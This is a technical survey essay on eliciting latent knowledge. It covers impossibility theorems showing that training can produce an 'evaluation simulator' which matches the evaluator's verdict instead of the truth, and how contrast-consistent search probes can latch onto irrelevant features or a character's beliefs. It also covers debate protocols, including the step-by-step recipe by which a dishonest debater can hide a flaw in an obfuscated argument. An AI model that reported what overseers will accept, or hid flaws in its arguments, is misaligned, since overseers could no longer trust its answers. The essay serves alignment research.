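| Snippet | Share in training | Share in later use | Honest answer | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 60% | 50% | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | 40% | 20% | Incorrect | Incorrect |
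| Hidden bug | 0% | 30% | Incorrect | Correct |

An honest agent, which reports its own best guess, and an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict both earn the full reward in training. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator, a more general name for ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. In later use, the evaluator is right only 70% of the time. The honest agent is still always right, but the evaluation simulator always agrees with the evaluator, so it is also right only 70% of the time.

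Now suppose hidden bugs make up 1% of the training snippets, and the evaluator still approves all of them. The honest agent earns an average reward of 0.99 and the simulator earns 1, so the two no longer tie.

The result can change if the evaluator misses only some of the hidden bugs and the agent can't tell which. If the evaluator misses 60% of them, the answer "correct" earns 0.6 on average for a hidden bug and "incorrect" earns 0.4, so the best policy is still dishonest. If the evaluator misses 40%, the averages reverse and the best policy is honest.

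### The impossibility theorems

Lemma 1 is about goals in general. Suppose two reward functions favour exactly the same policies throughout training, but on some new distribution the best policies for the second score very badly on the first. Suppose also that the training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. Then, according to the lemma, the strategy may produce an agent that pursues the second goal on the new distribution.

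To prove this, Friedl and colleagues choose an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere and has a correct model of the world. This agent performs perfectly in training because the two goals agree there. The strategy may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some on a distribution outside it. The lemma's two goals are now to give the true answer and to match the evaluator, which agree in training but differ wherever the evaluator is wrong. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

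One step in this proof is not rigorous. Lemma 1 requires the second goal's best policies to score very badly on the first, but an evaluator who makes one rare mistake lowers the simulator's average reward very little. The step needs mistakes that are common enough to lower it substantially. If we care only about whether the agent is ever dishonest, as ARC does, a single mistake is enough, regardless of the average reward.

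By Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The proof is that a robustly capable agent does whatever earns the highest reward, which here means predicting the evaluator's verdict even when it differs from the agent's own best guess.

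In the worked example, missing 60% of hidden bugs counts as a learnable mistake, but missing 40% does not. Labels can contain many errors without the theorem applying, as long as the correct verdict is the most likely one in every situation the agent can distinguish. An agent that notices more can distinguish more situations, which can make more mistakes learnable. For example, if the evaluator misses hidden bugs only late in the day and the agent can see the time, the mistakes become learnable even at an overall miss rate of 40%.

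The last step of this proof needs assumptions that the theorem does not state. To show that the agent believes something different from what it answers, Friedl and colleagues use their earlier result about honest and truthful answers. That result requires low regret across a wide range of changes to the environment, and observations that settle the question. An agent that performs perfectly on the training distributions might still meet neither condition. For example, it might never have learned to recognise hidden bugs, and so sincerely share the evaluator's opinion of the code. Its answer would then be false but honest, and ARC would not count it as a counterexample. The argument works if the theorem explicitly assumes both conditions.

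### How much the theorems cover

Theorem 5.2 makes ARC's story about the baseline rigorous. It defines the bad reporter exactly and proves that this reporter fits perfect training data just as well as an honest one does. The agent in the proof also has a correct model of the world, so it knows the right answer whenever its observations determine it.

The theorem assumes indifference in place of an argument about training, so it does not show that training would produce this reporter. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once we know that the simulator does perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. ARC had already rejected the baseline for much the same reason.

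Indifference also does not establish how likely training is to produce each agent. Suppose there are ten kinds of hidden bug, all absent from training, and for each kind the agent always gives either the honest answer or the evaluator's. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different agents do perfectly in training. One is honest about all ten kinds, one agrees with the evaluator about all ten, and 1,022 are mixtures. If training picked among them at random, it would produce the completely honest agent about 0.1% of the time, and the pure evaluation simulator just as often. Real training does not pick at random, and the theorem does not establish which agents it is more likely to produce.

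The theorem covers only indifferent strategies, although the paper's abstract describes the result as ruling out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. A strategy can use feedback on behaviour alone and still not be indifferent, because its learning algorithm may be biased towards some agents, as gradient descent is. The formal definition of a training algorithm also includes a rule that ignores the data and always returns an honest agent. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule isn't indifferent. Nobody knows how to write such a rule, but the formalism doesn't account for what developers are able to build.

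A regulariser breaks the indifference in the same way. If developers penalise complexity, the outcome depends on whether the honest agent or the simulator is simpler, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that inspect the AI's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as one direction for practical work. Most of ARC's report is about these two kinds of strategy and ways to obtain better data, so the theorem proves the first counterexample but not the later ones.

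Theorem 5.1 is stronger in this respect, because a preference between equally good agents makes no difference if the simulator alone earns the highest reward. A developer could avoid this result only if training stopped short of the highest reward or if a penalty on simulators outweighed the reward the honest agent loses. In the worked example with 1% hidden bugs, the honest agent loses only 0.01 of reward, so a small penalty would be enough. Real training also often stops short of the optimum, as it did in the weak-to-strong experiments.

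Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question refers clearly to one of them. The reward formula in the main text also assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only from lack of information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. ARC's human simulator, by contrast, reasons in a Bayes net that may lack the relevant concepts.

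An example from Christiano and colleagues shows what these assumptions leave out. An AI explains influenza by viruses, while its overseers believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes it. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer "yes", because the overseers use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the answer should be "no". The AI's model contains no variable for miasma, so the definition of honesty in terms of shared variables does not determine the right answer in either case. ARC would reject this as a counterexample because the overseers' concept is too vague, but a clear concept missing from the AI's model would raise the same difficulty.

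### Guarantees from easy cases

The LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* is an earlier attempt at an impossibility result. It considers a method that learns to answer a yes-or-no question from a finite set of easy cases with correct labels. To count as a solution, the method's reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

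Together these requirements seem surprisingly strong. Because every "yes" is certain to be right, developers can add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. The post expresses doubt that a few easy examples could contain so much information and suggests that no method can meet both requirements, but it reports that an attempt to prove this formally fell short.

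One commenter showed that the process could continue forever without making much progress. Suppose the question is whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and the easy essays have fewer than 100,000 characters. The first improvement handles essays with one extra blank space at the end by deleting the space. The next handles two spaces, and so on. Every round adds new cases, but the method never handles essays that are long for any other reason.

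The same commenter proposed a simpler argument. If two settings have all the same easy labels but different right answers to some hard case, a method that has to be safe in both can't answer "yes" to that case. The direct translator and the human simulator correspond to such a pair, because the labels could mean "the diamond is there" or "a human would conclude that the diamond is there". A method that has to be safe under every meaning that fits the easy labels can never answer "yes" to a new case, since some meaning always makes the answer "no".

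One of the writers replied that the same argument would prove that a computer can't learn to tell cats from dogs, because the labels on any set of pictures also fit many other distinctions. Both points seem right. Learning works because the learner prefers some distinctions to others, but relying on that preference means success is no longer absolutely guaranteed. So an impossibility proof for ELK would, again, have to deal with inductive bias.

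A weaker guarantee may not be enough for the repeated process to work. Suppose each reporter wrongly answers "yes" in 1% of the cases where the truth is "no". Developers could train two reporters on different sensors and accept a "yes" only if both agree. They would then wrongly accept a "yes" in 0.01% of those cases if the reporters' errors are independent, but still in 1% if both reporters make the same errors. Another commenter argued that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, because both depend on the same laws of physics.

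### When a translation must exist

Formalising ARC's harder stories requires describing two agents with different concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) made an early attempt, for an agent that replaces its old model of the world with a new one. The agent's goals assign a value to each state of the old model. The paper proposes translating each state s of the new model into a state φ(s) of the old one, then applying the old goals to φ(s). The function φ should make the two models' predictions about sensory data as similar as possible.

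Christiano and colleagues believe this proposal is open to a counterexample like those for their own regularisers. In the vault, a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same footage, so similar predictions about sensory data would not by themselves distinguish the two.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ (mediation), so that someone who knows it would learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when the value of hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and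 from X₂ alone (redundancy).

The temperature of a gas is approximately such a variable. You can estimate it from a small region of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant region. Any agent that explains the connection between the two regions must therefore have something in its model from which you can calculate the temperature.

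To prove that redundancy is sufficient, suppose that X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable. The two parts then share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because the rules allow Bob to use X₁ as his hidden variable. Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if X₁ reveals it. The same argument applies to X₂.

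This result covers the ontology mismatch that Friedl and colleagues set aside, and it supports the builder for some concepts. But it helps little with a hidden theft, because redundancy requires each part of the evidence to reveal the fact. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras and Alice's variable is whether the diamond is in the room. If a robber can fake both pictures, neither reveals the answer and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

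An approximate version of the theorem holds under small violations of its conditions, measured in bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly and each part of the evidence leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Suppose the diamond is there 90% of the time, visibly missing 9% of the time and missing behind faked pictures 1% of the time. Either picture alone leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable leaves no more than 0.16 bits. But a variable that records only what the cameras show would meet this guarantee, because hidden thefts are too rare to add much to the average uncertainty. Nobody could then learn about any hidden theft from Bob's model.

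In ELK, Bob is the predictor, and the breaker assumes that the predictor's model contains the missing information. The theorem neither confirms nor contradicts this assumption. It also doesn't affect ARC's story about the complexity penalty, because that story depends on the length of a translation, which Wentworth and Lorell do not address.

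## Has making a counterexample formal changed the verdict?

Two objections in research close to ELK have been formalized more fully than most of ARC's own stories. One concerns a method for finding truth inside a language model, and the other debates between AIs. Researchers first stated each objection in words and later proved something about it, so we can compare what the verbal and formal versions established.

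### Looking for truth by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a reporter without any labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
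2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone does not separate them.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

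For each question, the loss is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. The probe's final answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

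They argued that the method succeeded because few other features in a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth. But beliefs can be consistent without being true. A person who wrongly thinks the diamond is in the vault will also deny that it is missing, so ARC's human simulator would pass a consistency test. Huben raised a similar worry in 2022, that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features.

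### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the best loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a formal version of this worry that covers much more than beliefs. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and its final answer to each question is the value h assigns.

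The proof takes two lines. The first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is 0 because one of these is always 0.

Four invented questions show how little this has to do with truth. Let h be 1 if the question contains the letter "m".

| Question | True answer | Contains "m"? | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term |
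|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is ice hotter than fire? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe is right about two questions out of four, no better than guessing, yet its loss is zero. A probe that answered all four correctly but gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a loss of 0.01 per question, so training would select the probe that detects the letter. All 16 (2⁴) ways to assign 1 or 0 to the four questions have zero loss, including the one that gets every answer wrong.

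A real probe's outputs can only approach 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for ordinary probabilities. They start with any probe, choose any other set of answers, and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss.

This required a small correction to the loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the second term of the original loss is 0.04 before the replacement and 0.01 after it. Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias towards low probabilities and also used the corrected loss in their experiments.

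The theorems refute the claim that the loss singles out truth, but they do not show that CCS fails. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe might be unable to express the probes in the theorems, or that training might not find them. ARC's stories also describe possible failures without showing that training would produce them.

### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features training picks out. In their main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each method from 50 random starting points. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into clusters.

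| What the researchers added to the text | CCS | The other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, after a film review | Many probes identified the word perfectly; accuracy on the review fell to chance | Mostly identified the word |
| A random opinion on the review from a character called Alice | Predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's | Same |
| Examples in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism | Nearly half the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies | Stayed accurate |

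The third case is the closest to a human simulator. Alice had not yet answered the final question, so a probe that followed her had to detect what she would say. The probes differed only in their random starting values, but some followed Alice and the rest classified companies correctly. The same loss, data and model therefore produced both kinds of reporter.

The second case is easier to explain without assuming that the probe tracked anyone's beliefs. The prompt first gave Alice's view, "positive" or "negative", and ended with one of the same two words. The probe could have detected whether the two words matched. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and do not claim to know which explanation is right. Either way, the probe did not identify the sentiment of the review.

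The wording of the prompt also mattered when nobody had planted a distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate. But developers who didn't know the right answers would have no principled way to choose the wording.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. This agrees with the tests on quirky models, in which unsupervised methods recovered less of the truth than supervised ones.

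### Can a network represent such features?

The experiments do not establish how far the theorem's "any feature" applies to real networks. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations has more adjustable weights than the 2,000 texts in 1,000 training pairs, so it can usually fit almost any mixture of answers to the training questions. But it will give the same kind of answer to new questions only if the network represents the relevant feature.

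The network also has to represent the feature in a particular way. To find "Banana" or "Shed", a CCS probe must give a high probability to texts with "Shed" and "Yes" and to texts with "Banana" and "No", and a low probability to the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two simpler features match.

If the network stores only the two simpler features, each in its own direction, no linear probe can do this. The probe's score is then a constant plus one amount that depends on the word and another that depends on the answer. The two combinations that should score high therefore have the same total score as the two that should score low, so they cannot both score higher than the other two.

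Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the theorem, suggested that language models tend to represent the XOR of two features even when it has no obvious use. Sam Marks doubted this and ran experiments to disprove it, but reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

One explanation is that XORs appear by accident. A commenter on the same post suggested that neurons take part in several computations at once, and that a neuron already activated by one feature responds less to another. A single neuron of this kind is enough. Let a and b be 0 or 1, and suppose the neuron outputs a + b but can't go above 1. Then

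2 × (neuron's output) − a − b

is 1 when exactly one of the features is present and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that can read a, b and the neuron can therefore read their XOR, although the network never set out to compute it.

This makes the theorem more relevant to real models, but not every feature can be equally available. Fifty basic features can be combined by XOR in about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, ways, far more than a network has activations. Marks discusses the possibility that basic features are more prominent than their XORs, which would help to explain why linear probes work at all. Truth has no advantage here, because CCS also has to read it as an XOR. The text is true only if its last word matches the right answer.

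Follow-up work has therefore concentrated on prominence. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final "Yes" or "No", and then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge. Its method groups similar activations and subtracts each group's average. If all the "Banana" texts are in one group, the subtraction removes what led the probe to give them all the same answer. It would not remove Alice's views on companies as easily, because her answers vary within the group.

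The objection was initially that other beliefs are also consistent. In the formal version, the objection is that the loss does not distinguish truth from anything else. However, most of the evidence that CCS can fail in practice came from training the probes.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judges between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to answer alone. The debaters break a claim into smaller claims and focus on the ones they dispute, until they reach one the human can judge. The purpose is close to that of ELK, because Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, wanted a mechanism that lets people learn anything a model knows.

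They tried debate in 2020 with human debaters and judges, using physics questions, and found a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal mistake, without either debater knowing where it was. The recipe is roughly:

1. Choose a smaller claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
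2. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Repeat the procedure until you have enough claims to make the answer look proved.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number. An honest debater can show with a standard test that it has prime factors, although finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factors are below X and none are above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. They found the physics arguments harder to distinguish from honest ones.

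Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they contain a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake, so a correct argument and a flawed one look almost the same to the judge. If a false conclusion required mistakes in at least 10% of the steps, 50 random checks would have about a 99.5% chance of finding a mistake.

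Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small or robust to mistakes, so that a random search would be likely to find a flaw. Unlike the SmartVault's human simulator, the bad strategy in this story was one that people had carried out. But Barnes and Christiano had no proof that a better set of rules could not defeat it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, state the problem in terms of computation. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers simple questions correctly. A problem breaks down into q smaller claims, and each of those into q more, for d levels, until the oracle can judge what remains. An obfuscated argument is a breakdown that one debater can produce with little computation, but in which neither debater has enough computation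 to find the false claim.

Their solution changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, divides the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she is right, and the possible reward grows each round. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

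Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice can gain only by finding a claim whose probability is clearly wrong, but whichever claim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, he is off by about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

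- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers and her argument is stable, in a sense explained below, she can secure an average reward of about R by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power than Alice can hold her average reward to about R times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

If Alice is right 80% of the time, she can therefore expect at most about 0.8R, and she does better by being right more often. Obfuscation no longer benefits her, even if her dishonest arguments are unstable.

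### What "stable" means

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't cause a large error in the probability of the main claim. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, notes an error in the original main theorem and corrects the stability condition.

A majority vote among three true claims shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose Bob may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points about each claim. The original condition applied this limit to each claim given the outcomes of the earlier ones. The chance that at least two of the three come out false is then at most

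3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The corrected condition limits only how often each claim is false overall, so Bob can make his errors coincide. He can give a 5% probability to each of the three ways in which exactly two claims are false. Each claim is then false 10% of the time, but a majority of them are false 15% of the time, so taking the majority increases the error instead of reducing it.

The corrected version calls this factor ρ and requires it to stay limited at every level. It equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from earlier work in computer science. For a majority vote, ρ is the number of claims said to be true divided by the number of those that would have to be false to change the result. If 66 of 99 claims are said to be true, 17 of them would have to be false, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 are said to be true, one false claim changes the result, so ρ is 50.

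### What the conditions leave out

Stability excludes many correct arguments, including mathematical proofs in which an error in any step can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise that they need stability for usefulness, not safety, because an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument when stability fails. But an honest Alice with a long and delicate proof may be unable to win too.

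Barnes made this point in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the work. She was impressed by the formalisation, but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original question was how to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones with the same structure. One can always avoid accepting dishonest arguments by rejecting any that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved her original examples.

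The theorem also requires Alice to know the answer to every smaller claim. A model might instead reach a correct conclusion by learned intuition and have no argument that people could follow. Barnes noted that, for this reason, even a better debate protocol would not solve all of ELK. The SmartVault's hidden theft might be such a case, if the predictor's reasons involve concepts that humans lack.

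Other conditions concern the people and the training:

- **Human judgment.** The oracle is correct by definition. If people make the same mistake every time, for example by trusting any claim that sounds positive, Alice can exploit it.
- **Similar debaters.** Bob's strategy is built out of Alice's. Irving agreed in the comments that a much stronger Alice could hide things that Bob would miss.
- **Independent evidence.** One way to make an argument stable is to take a vote among many pieces of evidence, but they have to be independent, and the protocol does not check this.
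- **Finding Bob.** The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so developers cannot run it. It shows that a good Bob exists, and leaves it to ordinary training to find one.

The last condition reverses the usual position in ELK, because here the builder relies on a strategy that training might not find.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such debaters on reading-comprehension questions, mostly with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Bob's estimates did not improve reliably, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their debates were short, Alice's smaller claims often had little to do with the main one, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Since Alice hardly changed during training,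 the experiment gives little information about what a more capable model would learn from the rewards.

### A limit on every such protocol

A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to settling the original objection. It gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

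Their example is a claim that Alice supports with published papers, where the majority decides. She says that two thirds of the papers support it. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, and catches a lie with probability

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

This is 1/ρ, since ρ is 4. Over d levels, the chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim splits into 99 at each of three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 300 runs would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

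The new guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held on average over many. Honesty is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only as a black box. When the best available breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. If every step of a proof is necessary and the proof is split in half 20 times, ρ is 2 at each level. Finding a flaw then takes about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million, which is no less work than checking all of the proof's million steps.

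Barnes and Christiano had reached nearly the same conclusion in words six years earlier. The mathematics confirmed it for a precisely defined class of protocols and replaced "small or robust" with a calculable number. It also showed which assumption to challenge, namely that a protocol treats human judgment as a black box that only returns answers. Li and colleagues argue that further progress requires protocols that use some structure in that judgment.

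### ARC's move to mathematical estimation

ARC now spends much of its time on a different kind of mathematics. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher gives a personal account of the programme. The programme's central idea is to estimate how a neural network behaves from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The researcher illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers have a total score of 40, ordinary sampling extrapolates from them to the rest and gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's alternative starts with an estimate of 0, on the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score provides no information about another's. The 1,000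 known scores then change the estimate only by their own contribution to the average, 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

This estimate can be very poor if the starting assumption is wrong. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, the failure has a structural reason that someone can give the estimator as advice.

The matching sampling principle is a mathematical version of part of this hope. It is the claim that, for every network design and level of precision, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. ARC has such an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, and it is more efficient than sampling when the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

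Trained networks do not have random weights, so ARC hopes to record the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimate. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action and train the model to lower that probability. Unlike testing, this would not require anyone to see the action first. If a model misbehaved on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

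ARC would also address obfuscation, the scrambling that could disguise a human simulator, by watching the training process and noting each new structure as training adds it.

The account's reasons for this programme are that the matching sampling principle has produced many concrete technical problems and that progress on them has clarified the larger picture. The work is also easy to divide, because ARC can give different kinds of network to academics who already understand them. The account does not present the programme as a judgment on verbal counterexamples.

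Much of the programme is still informal. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that don't rely on samples. It also does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. The researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's earlier idea for telling whether the diamond looks safe for the normal reason, has advanced least. According to the 2026 account, nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside while working on explaining why models perform well.
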